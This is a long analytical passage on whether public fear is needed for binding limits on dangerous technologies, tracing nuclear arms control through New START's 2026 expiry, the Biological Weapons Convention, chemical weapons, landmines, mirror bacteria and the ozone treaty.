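Public fear of nuclear war grew again around 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, Ronald Reagan had campaigned on a military build-up, and NATO planned to station new American missiles in western Europe in response to Soviet ones. In the United States, the arms researcher Randall Forsberg called on both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In a 1982 poll, 75% of Americans favoured a freeze on production, according to The National Interest's *America and Russia Must Agree to Avoid a New Arms Race*. That June, about a million people demonstrated in New York.

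Reagan's officials began negotiating with the Soviet Union over medium-range missiles in November 1981 and over long-range ones in June 1982. These dates do not fit well with the common claim, repeated in the same article, that the freeze campaign forced Reagan to begin negotiating with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1985. By the time Gorbachev took office in March 1985, the movement was well past its peak and Reagan had won re-election, carrying 49 states.

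If protest moved Reagan, it more likely did so earlier, just before the 1981 talks opened, when he proposed the "zero option". NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its existing ones. The offer was partly a response to the protests in Europe, and some of its supporters in the Pentagon liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, but six years later Gorbachev accepted much the same terms, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Public pressure may therefore have led Reagan to propose the treaty's eventual terms, though as a public relations move.

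In *Nuclear Fears* (2022), Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, takes the opposite view of the protests. He says that western governments did not yield, and that the European peace movement never had the support of most of the population. He adds that Moscow encouraged western fears to divert attention from its own human rights record. His claim that governments did not yield is hard to dispute, since NATO's missiles began to arrive in November 1983 despite some of the largest demonstrations in Europe since the war. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Many who share Rühle's view go further and argue that the deployment made the treaty possible, because it gave the Soviet Union something to gain by scrapping its own missiles. This argument fits the terms of the treaty well, but it does not explain why Moscow refused those terms for so long.

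On 20 November 1983, in the same week as the first deployments in West Germany, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. The political scientist William Adams and his colleagues polled people just before and after the broadcast and found that their opinions on arms policy hardly changed. The psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that the film had more effect on how bleak viewers expected life after a nuclear war to be, and on their willingness to act to prevent one. After three years of the freeze debate, most viewers already thought that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so they had less to learn from the film.

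The film's most influential viewer was President Reagan, who saw an advance copy in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Within weeks he received a Pentagon briefing on American plans for nuclear war and learned that a NATO exercise seemed to have genuinely alarmed Soviet leaders. His speeches became more conciliatory in January 1984. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and had said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, so the film did not convert him, but it seems to have strengthened his conviction.

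Reagan and Gorbachev made the same statement jointly at Geneva in November 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts that they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986 but disagreed over Reagan's planned missile defence system. Early in 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on medium-range missiles conditional on one about defences, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty later that year. They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch.

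The best rival explanation is that Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985. The protests, the polling results and Reagan's presidency all predated him, but the talks had made no progress. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and needed calm abroad for his reforms at home. He was also alarmed by nuclear weapons, especially after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and he listened to Soviet scientists who had spent years in discussion with western physicists and doctors. Some of those westerners belonged to the antinuclear movement, so western public fear may have influenced him indirectly, but Soviet citizens had little influence.

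Protest probably helped start talks and influenced what Washington offered. But the treaty was not possible until two leaders feared the weapons themselves and one of them saw a benefit in accepting the offer.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, sets the broadest nuclear limits on paper. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It began with a sentence in the final document of a 2010 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences where doctors and scientists described those consequences to diplomats.

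The campaign for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons tried to revive fear, but it was aimed at officials. It drew no crowds like those of 1982, and in most countries few people noticed the treaty. Campaigners did much of the work, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition of groups from around the world, won the Nobel Peace Prize for its part. More than 70 states have joined the treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons, and nearly all had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any.

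States agreed to the prohibition treaty's binding limits without widespread public fear, so the treaty counts against the claim that such fear is necessary. It does not refute the narrower claim that fear is necessary to limit technologies that rival powers prize, because the states that prize nuclear weapons did not join. SALT and the ABM Treaty are much better counterexamples to that claim.

In May 2010, Perkovich and Acton observed that nuclear policy was not moving significant numbers of citizens to mobilise, even where they were free to do so. Yet the United States and Russia had signed New START a month earlier, agreeing to cap their deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), the treaty also capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700 and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

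### After New START

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 kept them from resuming. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American report that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year after the treaty ended, but without verification. President Trump called this a good idea.

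New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty. His officials objected that New START had never covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and they also wanted limits on China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part in disarmament talks at this stage. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, reports that Beijing wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first. Kang puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each.

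Russia says it will observe New START's limits as long as the United States does, but since February the two largest arsenals have had no legal restrictions for the first time in more than half a century, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

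Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev statement that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and did not mention negotiating cuts to their arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. A treaty did follow when Reagan and Gorbachev made the statement in 1985, but the two sides had already been arguing over specific missiles for four years.

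The lapse cannot be blamed on a public that feels safe. In a YouGov survey published in May 2025, between 41% and 55% of people in five western European countries thought another world war was likely within ten years, and large majorities expected such a war to involve nuclear weapons. In a survey six years earlier, described in The National Interest, about seven in ten Russians and Americans thought a new arms race was likely, and 87% of Russians and 74% of Americans wanted their countries to agree on limits.

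These answers have put little pressure on governments. Rühle notes that nuclear war has often ranked near the bottom when pollsters ask people what they fear most. Opinion on particular treaties also splits along party lines. When Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, after the United States had accused Russia of cheating, 54% of Americans opposed the decision but 73% of Republicans supported it. A president in that position can leave a treaty that most of the country wants to keep without losing many of his own voters.

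Fear of Russia also works against limits on nuclear weapons in some countries. Rühle cites a German poll, taken after the invasion of Ukraine, in which a majority wanted American nuclear weapons to stay in Germany. Hundreds of thousands of people had marched against those weapons there in 1983.

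## How were biological weapons banned with so little public alarm?

A frightened public supported nuclear arms control at least some of the time. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had very little such support, yet on paper it is stricter than any nuclear treaty that the nuclear powers have joined. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins (poisons made by living things) unless the types and quantities have a peaceful justification. They must also destroy any such weapons they hold. Because the rule depends on purpose rather than a list of diseases, it also covers germs that did not exist in 1972.

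Few people had seen what these weapons could do. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, but American officials gave the scientists responsible immunity in exchange for their data, and the attacks remained little known in the West for decades.

### Dead sheep and a policy review

On 13 March 1968 an air force jet sprayed VX, a nerve agent, in a test over the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. It released the liquid too high, and the wind carried some of it to valleys where more than 6,000 grazing sheep died. The accident is the best-known event in the history of the biological weapons ban, although VX is a chemical weapon. Ramsden (1971), in *The Ban on Biological Weapons*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college, reports that the bad publicity soon faded but the army's slowness to admit responsibility damaged its credibility.

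The controversy revived in 1969. In February an NBC television programme caught the attention of Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, who began asking the army questions it would not answer. That spring the army announced a plan to move 27,000 tons of obsolete chemical weapons from Colorado to New Jersey and dump most of them at sea. In July the press revealed that 24 Americans on the Japanese island of Okinawa had needed treatment for exposure to nerve gas, which showed that the United States was storing it overseas. The Senate voted 91 to 0 in August to restrict the transport, storage and testing of chemical and biological weapons.

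By then the Nixon administration was already reviewing its policy. Declassified papers in Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001) show that Defence Secretary Melvin Laird proposed a review on 30 April because he expected growing criticism. National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger ordered one four weeks later.

Kissinger also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague who had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), the two men ran into each other at an airport. Meselson gave Kissinger papers arguing that germ weapons were risky and of little use to the United States.

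Meselson made a similar argument to senators that April, in testimony later published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He said that germs take days to make people ill, which would give the victim time to fire all its nuclear missiles, since disease would not damage them. The attacker also could not be sure the germs would work, because the result depends on the weather and on how well people resist infection. Meselson concluded that germ weapons were useless as a major threat between nuclear powers but had some advantages for small or poor countries without nuclear weapons. So by continuing to develop them, the United States would be perfecting a weapon that it did not need and that weaker enemies might copy.

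On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether, ordered the American stocks destroyed and confined research to defence. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons. The announcement did not cover toxins, which are chemicals but are made by living things. Nixon renounced those in February 1970. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits Meselson for that decision.

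### From one country's decision to a treaty

Britain had already proposed an international ban. Diplomats had discussed chemical and biological weapons together for years without success, and in 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Britain presented a draft treaty in July 1969. It had little to lose, since it had shut down its own biological weapons programme in the 1950s, as had Canada and France, according to NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

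The Soviet Union objected that a separate treaty on biological weapons might intensify the race in chemical arms, and in September 1969 it proposed a ban on both. In March 1971 it agreed to a treaty covering only biological weapons and toxins. The two superpowers presented identical drafts that August. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross.

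The US Senate did not approve the convention during Nixon's first term, according to the State Department's official history. The main obstacle was a dispute over the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which Nixon had also sent to the Senate. Senators and the White House disagreed about whether the protocol covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. After they settled this, the Senate approved both treaties unanimously in December 1974.

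### How far did the public notice?

Pollsters seem to have asked almost nothing about germ weapons in these years. But when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, they mostly answered Vietnam, the economy or unrest at home. Some people may have worried about germ weapons, but few can have thought the issue urgent.

The press did cover the ban. Time's *Defense* called chemical and biological agents some of the most repugnant weapons in the American arsenal when it reported Nixon's decision. The headlines collected in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* show that the Times of London, the Guardian, the Daily Telegraph and the New York Times reported on the treaty. The Times marked its signing with an editorial headed "One Horror is Put Aside". Many of the other headlines concern drafting disputes, such as Britain's refusal to sponsor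 the American and Soviet text. A careful newspaper reader would have known about the treaty, but the headlines don't suggest that readers were frightened.

There was some public concern in 1969, and historians differ over how much it mattered. Wampler writes that the Vietnam War had fuelled growing public criticism of the biological programme, and that the administration felt an urgent need to respond. Soviet officials also claimed that Nixon had given in to public pressure. Ramsden thinks Congress mattered more than the public. He counts about 75 entries on chemical and biological warfare in the Congressional Record in the eleven months before Nixon's announcement, and doubts there would have been a review without McCarthy and his allies. He also quotes testimony that army secrecy had until recently kept biological weapons from alarming doctors and the public.

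Most of the pressure concerned chemicals, whoever applied it. People in Colorado and New Jersey objected to trains carrying nerve gas, and critics of the Vietnam War objected to tear gas and defoliants. Ramsden concludes that domestic pressure alone would not have produced a ban on biological weapons. It forced the government to review both its chemical and biological programmes, and the government then gave up the biological one, which it valued less. Someone who thinks fear is necessary could plausibly argue that fear of gas started the process that led to Nixon's decision, but there is little sign of any such pressure on the diplomats who agreed the treaty two years later.

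### Why Washington gave them up

The official explanation was that the weapons were not worth having. The National Security Council found them unsuited to retaliation, and Nixon spoke of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Ramsden thinks this was the deciding factor. Cost was not decisive, because chemical and biological weapons together took up less than 0.5% of the defence budget, and most of that went on chemical weapons.

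In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the American programme, the biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker doubts the official explanation. Secret field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. Tucker finds it more plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", which hostile countries could build cheaply to counter the American nuclear arsenal. Nixon's announcement would then have been meant to mislead those countries into thinking germ weapons were not worth the effort.

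These two explanations are compatible, because a weapon can add little to the security of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads and still be very useful to a country with none. Meselson had made both points to the senators. If Tucker is right, officials feared something that had not yet happened and that few voters had considered. The United States also had more to gain from a ban because it already had a stronger weapon.

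Moral revulsion probably made the decision easier. In July 1969 Nixon sent a message to the disarmament talks in Geneva, but the version read out there lacked a sentence about the "horror and revulsion" that these weapons arouse. He had the full text read at the end of the month, which Ramsden takes as a sign of how strongly he felt. But revulsion cannot explain why the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, because people had felt it for decades and also felt it about poison gas, which Nixon kept.

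Expert persuasion is a more plausible explanation. According to a New York Times report that Ramsden cites, many people in Washington thought Meselson deserved the most credit. The president's science advisers had separately recommended giving up all offensive biological weapons. Like the networks of experts who shaped nuclear arms control, these scientists advised officials on what was in the country's interest. But the scientists' petition had gone to President Johnson in February 1967, and he did not renounce the weapons. The same advice succeeded under Nixon, who faced trouble in Congress and wanted credit as a peacemaker. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved it.

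Laird acknowledged that he had to overcome opposition from the service chiefs, though they did not fight the decision in public once Nixon had made it. Overruling them about a weapon central to American defence would have been much harder, whatever the scientists said.

None of this explains why the Soviet Union agreed, although Meselson's argument should have applied equally there because it also had a large nuclear arsenal. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), Soviet leaders supported the ban without intending to comply. Their intentions in 1971 are hard to establish, though there is no doubt about what they did afterwards.

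### A treaty without inspectors

The convention has no inspectors. The British draft of 1969 would have allowed the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged attacks and banned research aimed at producing weapons. The final text contains neither provision. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they thought germ programmes were too easy to hide for inspection to work, and partly because they did not expect a cheater to gain much.

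From about 1973, within two years of signing the ban, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme, using a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Wampler suggests that Soviet suspicion of the United States was probably one motive. The Americans did end their offensive programme, but in 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order.

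In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. Meselson thought for years that the meat explanation was plausible. He later led the team that showed it was wrong, by mapping where the victims had been and finding that the locations fell in a narrow band downwind of the plant. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had by then acknowledged the military's responsibility.

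The Sverdlovsk accident could have served as a warning, since it was the deadliest known accident in a germ weapons programme and showed that a superpower was probably breaking the treaty. But Soviet citizens did not know what had happened, and foreigners could not be sure. In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks. The agreement was not legally binding, and many governments have failed to keep it.

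The Biological Weapons Convention is good evidence that binding limits don't need public fear, but poor evidence that this holds for weapons rivals value, because the United States no longer valued biological weapons when it signed, and the Soviet Union, which apparently did, ignored the ban. Perhaps a frightened public would have insisted on inspections. Events in 2001 provide some evidence on that question.

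### The anthrax letters

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits by inspectors. In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected it. Its officials doubted that the protocol would catch cheats, and worried that it would expose defensive research and companies' confidential information. Other governments were unwilling to go ahead without the United States.

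Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, letters containing anthrax spores reached news organisations and two senators' offices. Five people died. Americans worried about opening their mail, and public awareness of biological weapons "increased tremendously", according to the Belfer Center's summary of Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). That December, Wampler noted that the spores closely resembled those from the old American programme. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. If fear were enough to bring about a binding limit, this was a good opportunity. A draft text was ready, the weapon had killed people in the United States, and negotiators were due to meet in Geneva that November.

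The protocol was not revived. On the last day of that meeting, the American delegation proposed ending the mandate of the group that had negotiated it, and the conference adjourned for a year. The US government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American, and Congress put billions of dollars into drugs and biodefence laboratories. In 2004 the Security Council passed a binding rule that all states must make it illegal for terrorists to acquire biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Fear of terrorism helped bring this about, but the rule did not give anyone the right to inspect a government's own laboratories.

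Fear may even have made inspection harder to accept. A government that expects an attack wants more research on the germs an enemy might use, and has more reason to hide what its defences cannot stop. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security in conventional arms control. The test is imperfect because the Bush administration had already rejected the protocol, and because Americans mainly feared terrorists, whom a treaty between governments restrains only indirectly. If the fear had come first, the administration might have found the protocol harder to reject.

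Nearly 190 states belonged to the convention by 2026, but it still had no inspectors. In December 2022 its members set up a working group on verification and compliance. They wanted it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and at the latest before the next review conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Neither initiative has produced a legal duty to admit inspectors. The American government says Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, but both countries deny it.

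### Poison gas, which people had seen

Chemical weapons make a useful comparison because millions of people knew what they did. Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, and blinded veterans were a familiar sight in Europe afterwards. According to EBSCO's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972*, this led states to adopt the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

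Even with that memory fresh, the protocol did not stop states from developing and stockpiling gas, and many reserved the right to use it if an enemy did so first. The US Senate would not approve the protocol in 1926, after veterans' groups, the chemical industry and the army's own chemical branch campaigned against it. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s despite having ratified the protocol, and Japan used it in China.

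Revulsion still had some effect. President Roosevelt said during the Second World War that civilised opinion had outlawed gas, according to the National WWII Museum, and the United States never used it in combat in that war. But the museum also reports that Gallup asked Americans in March 1945 whether they would approve of using gas on the Japanese if it would shorten the war, so its use was evidently still open to debate. Because each side also knew that the other could retaliate, it is hard to tell how much of the restraint was moral.

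States did not ban the possession of chemical weapons until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which requires members to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors. In 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas and killed thousands of people. Photographs of dead families appeared around the world. The attack strengthened support for a ban, but the talks had been under way since the early 1980s, and the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of short-notice inspections in 1987. The end of the Cold War made agreement much easier, as did the support of the chemical industry, which did not want to be associated with poison gas.

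In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention had opened for signature two years earlier, so the attack can only have affected ratification. Japan ratified within six months. In the United States, supporters of the treaty cited Tokyo repeatedly before the Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Here public alarm seems to have helped get a finished treaty ratified. The same cult had sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, but it used a harmless strain and hardly anyone noticed.

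The ban on possessing chemical weapons came two decades after the one on biological weapons, so the visible suffering caused by gas did not make states act sooner. That suffering may have helped make the later treaty stricter, but chemical weapons are also easier to check for, because a militarily useful stock of nerve agent takes tons of identifiable chemicals, whereas a small vaccine plant can grow enough germs for an attack. Armies also still considered gas a usable weapon in the 1970s and 1980s, so governments were less willing to give it up without proof that others had done the same.

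### Limits agreed in advance

States have sometimes accepted limits before any disaster. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and allows members to inspect each other's stations at any time. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, negotiated it. Their scientists had worked together in Antarctica in 1957 and 1958, and their governments wanted to avoid a conflict over territorial claims. Public fear wasn't necessary because no government was giving up anything it urgently wanted, which is also why the Soviet Union could accept inspections there that it refused on its own soil.

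The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. It is a less clear example of agreement without public fear, because the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed many Americans in 1957, and an American nuclear test in space had damaged satellites in 1962. Still, most people were not thinking about orbiting bombs when diplomats negotiated the treaty. Military planners had also concluded that a bomb in orbit would be expensive, hard to control and less accurate than a missile launched from the ground. Both superpowers kept their spy satellites and their ground-based missiles, which pass through space on the way to a target.

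The ban on blinding lasers is harder to explain by a lack of military value, because several armies were developing them. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in the 1980s, and the Red Cross brought together eye specialists, psychologists and military lawyers to discuss what such weapons would do. In 1995 a Chinese company advertised a portable laser that could damage an enemy's eyes. That October states adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon had opposed a ban but changed its policy shortly before, after pressure from human rights groups and members of Congress.

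No army had yet blinded soldiers with lasers on a large scale, and there were no mass protests. But most people can imagine losing their sight, so campaigners did not need a disaster to make the harm vivid to officials. They also asked armies to give up little, because the protocol on blinding laser weapons still allows lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people, the uses armies valued most.

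### Landmines and sympathy for victims

The campaign against landmines did reach a mass public, but mostly through sympathy. Canadians and Norwegians who supported the ban had no reason to fear stepping on a mine at home, but mines were killing and maiming thousands of people a year in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. Campaigners brought survivors to meet diplomats, and in January 1997 international media filmed Diana, Princess of Wales, walking through a partly cleared minefield in Angola.

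Canada's government invited willing states to sign a treaty by the end of 1997, without waiting for the major powers to agree. That December, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. American officials said they needed mines to defend South Korea.

Sympathy for mine victims led many members to destroy large stocks that their armies had considered useful, but it had less effect once members felt threatened. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they might need mines to defend their borders. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. People in those countries still cared about mine victims, but fear of a Russian invasion now mattered more.

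### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones, but a mirror bacterium would reverse the handedness of all its molecules. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. The viruses and other microbes that keep natural bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with no way to recall them.

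They thought making such a bacterium was at least a decade away, and published a technical report of about 300 pages to support the warning. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had been trying to build mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project.

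This resembles the biologists' pause in gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s. In February 2025, many participants at a meeting to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on gene-splicing signed a statement against creating mirror life. Scientists, funders and officials met again in Paris in June and in Manchester in September to discuss where research should stop. An ethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells.

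The hardest question has been how far to extend the restraint. Individual mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and some may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Researchers who work on them worry that a broad ban would stop useful work. Others reply that some tools for making larger mirror molecules would also help researchers create a living mirror cell, so a limit on only the finished bacterium would come too late.

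The warning about mirror bacteria received wide press coverage without any sign of mass public worry. So far, scientists, funders and ethics committees have responded, and they have done so quickly, partly because few people have anything to lose, since no company sells mirror bacteria and no army is known to want them. States have not agreed a binding limit on research. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but it would not stop a laboratory from making one for a peaceful purpose.

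## Why was ozone depletion limited faster than climate change?

Nobody earns a living from mirror bacteria, whereas the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer brought in billions of dollars. States still agreed to halve their use of these chemicals only 13 years after the first scientific warning. Governments began negotiating over climate change in 1991, but the world emits more greenhouse gas now than it did then.

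Ozone depletion and climate change are both caused by invisible gases that can stay in the atmosphere for decades. In both cases, most of the harm comes later, and no country can prevent it alone. But ozone depletion was easy to picture, as a hole in the sky that lets in cancer-causing rays, and climate change was not. Comparing them is therefore a good test of how much a vivid danger helps countries reach agreement, unless the two problems also differed in other ways that mattered more.

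### Spray cans and skin cancer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974, before anyone had measured any ozone loss, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They argued that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, where radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone.

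Americans nevertheless soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007). Richard Benedick, who later became the chief American negotiator on ozone, says the market for CFC sprays collapsed between 1976 and 1978, before any government regulation. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays, and production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%. The United States had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use.

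The boycott is the best evidence of public concern in the ozone story, because people changed what they bought rather than just answering a poll. The fear was unusual, though, because giving up hairspray protected a person from the sun no more than it protected a neighbour who kept using it. Switching was also easy, since shops sold pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. Sunstein thinks Americans acted both because skin cancer is easy to picture and because they had to give up so little.

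Most Europeans were much less interested, and their governments settled for voluntary codes. The same chemicals and evidence thus led to a ban only where the public worried. This supports the view that public fear helps, but European governments also had commercial reasons to wait. Britain earned foreign currency by exporting CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers.

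By the early 1980s, US officials had lost enthusiasm too. In 1982, members of the US delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned the sprays if they had known what they knew by then. In 1983, the US government changed its position again and asked other countries to copy its ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing.

In March 1985, before the public had heard of an ozone hole, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information but set no limits on CFCs. They also agreed to keep working on a protocol that would set limits, and hoped to sign it in 1987.

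### What the hole changed

In May 1985, British scientists reported in *Nature* that early-spring ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Popular accounts credit this discovery with producing the Montreal Protocol. Moseman's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* calls it a "bolt from the blue" that spurred countries to act. The Option Space, a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, treats the hole as a warning shot, but says it worked only because diplomats and companies had already done much of the work.

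Formal negotiations on the protocol opened in December 1986, and countries signed it in Montreal in September 1987. This timing fits the popular story, but Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that most scientists at the time regarded the hole as an anomaly that did not match their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements over the middle latitudes, where most people live, had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone, and the few available readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had gone down. Negotiators who wanted controls therefore had good reason to leave the hole out of their case and rely on forecasts of what CFCs would do over several decades.

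Scientists established the link between CFCs and the ozone hole in March 1988, six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Some histories date this finding earlier. For example, the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) says the 1985 *Nature* paper found that CFCs were to blame. The *Nature* paper suggested chlorine as the cause, but other explanations remained open until an expedition measured the chemistry of the Antarctic air.

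Benedick's account probably understates the effect on people outside the negotiating room. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, news of the hole became a worldwide sensation, with rumours that the extra radiation was blinding sheep. In 1987 the US Senate voted 80 to 2 for an immediate freeze on CFCs, a prompt cut of at least half and their eventual elimination. Even diplomats who agreed that the hole proved nothing could still know that their voters had read about it. Benedick also has a reason to prefer his version, which credits scientists and negotiators.

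Still, the discovery of the ozone hole did not start the process, which was already under way, and it did not persuade the main opponents. The European Community went into the 1987 talks wanting a freeze, while the United States wanted a 95% cut. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998.

The ozone hole had a clearer effect on policy and industry once scientists knew its cause. Within weeks of the 1988 findings, DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, said it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase them out by 2000. Scientists had also found that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled without visible effect before it passed about two parts per billion and the ozone collapsed. This gave governments a level to return to, and the threshold experiments suggest that knowing such a level makes cooperation much easier.

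### A shield with a hole in it

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar tries to explain why the public understood ozone depletion but not climate change. He assumes that most people know little science and have little reason to learn more. He argues that they could follow the ozone problem because they already knew from popular culture the idea of a shield, harmful rays, and a hole that lets the rays through. Ungar calls these "bridging metaphors". He also thinks the hole produced a "hot crisis", in which the danger seemed immediate and relevant to daily life, such as when parents wondered whether their children should play outside.

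Most people knew about ozone depletion and climate change from descriptions rather than experience, and ozone depletion sounded much more worrying. Climate change had no comparably alarming image, because a greenhouse is a pleasant place and a few degrees of warming sounds mild.

Ungar's argument explains public concern better than it explains the treaty, since the countries where the images of ozone loss had the least effect also signed the protocol. The hole was not yet news when Americans stopped buying aerosols, so skin cancer and the idea of a shield must have persuaded them. The effect of the images is also hard to separate from the effect of the facts, since skin cancer frightened people partly because ozone loss really would have caused a great deal of it.

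Benedick says that the groups who wanted controls on CFCs stayed credible because they generally avoided predicting an apocalypse. After the hot summer of 1988, by contrast, magazines illustrated climate change with pictures of the Empire State Building or the Eiffel Tower half under water. When the next summers were normal, people lost interest, and the industries that opposed limits could easily attack such predictions.

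He offers no measurements to support this, and the ozone campaign was less restrained than he remembers. In 1985 American officials emphasised a new theory that ozone might suddenly collapse, and European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering". The exaggeration may have mattered less for ozone because the evidence was soon worse than the models had predicted.

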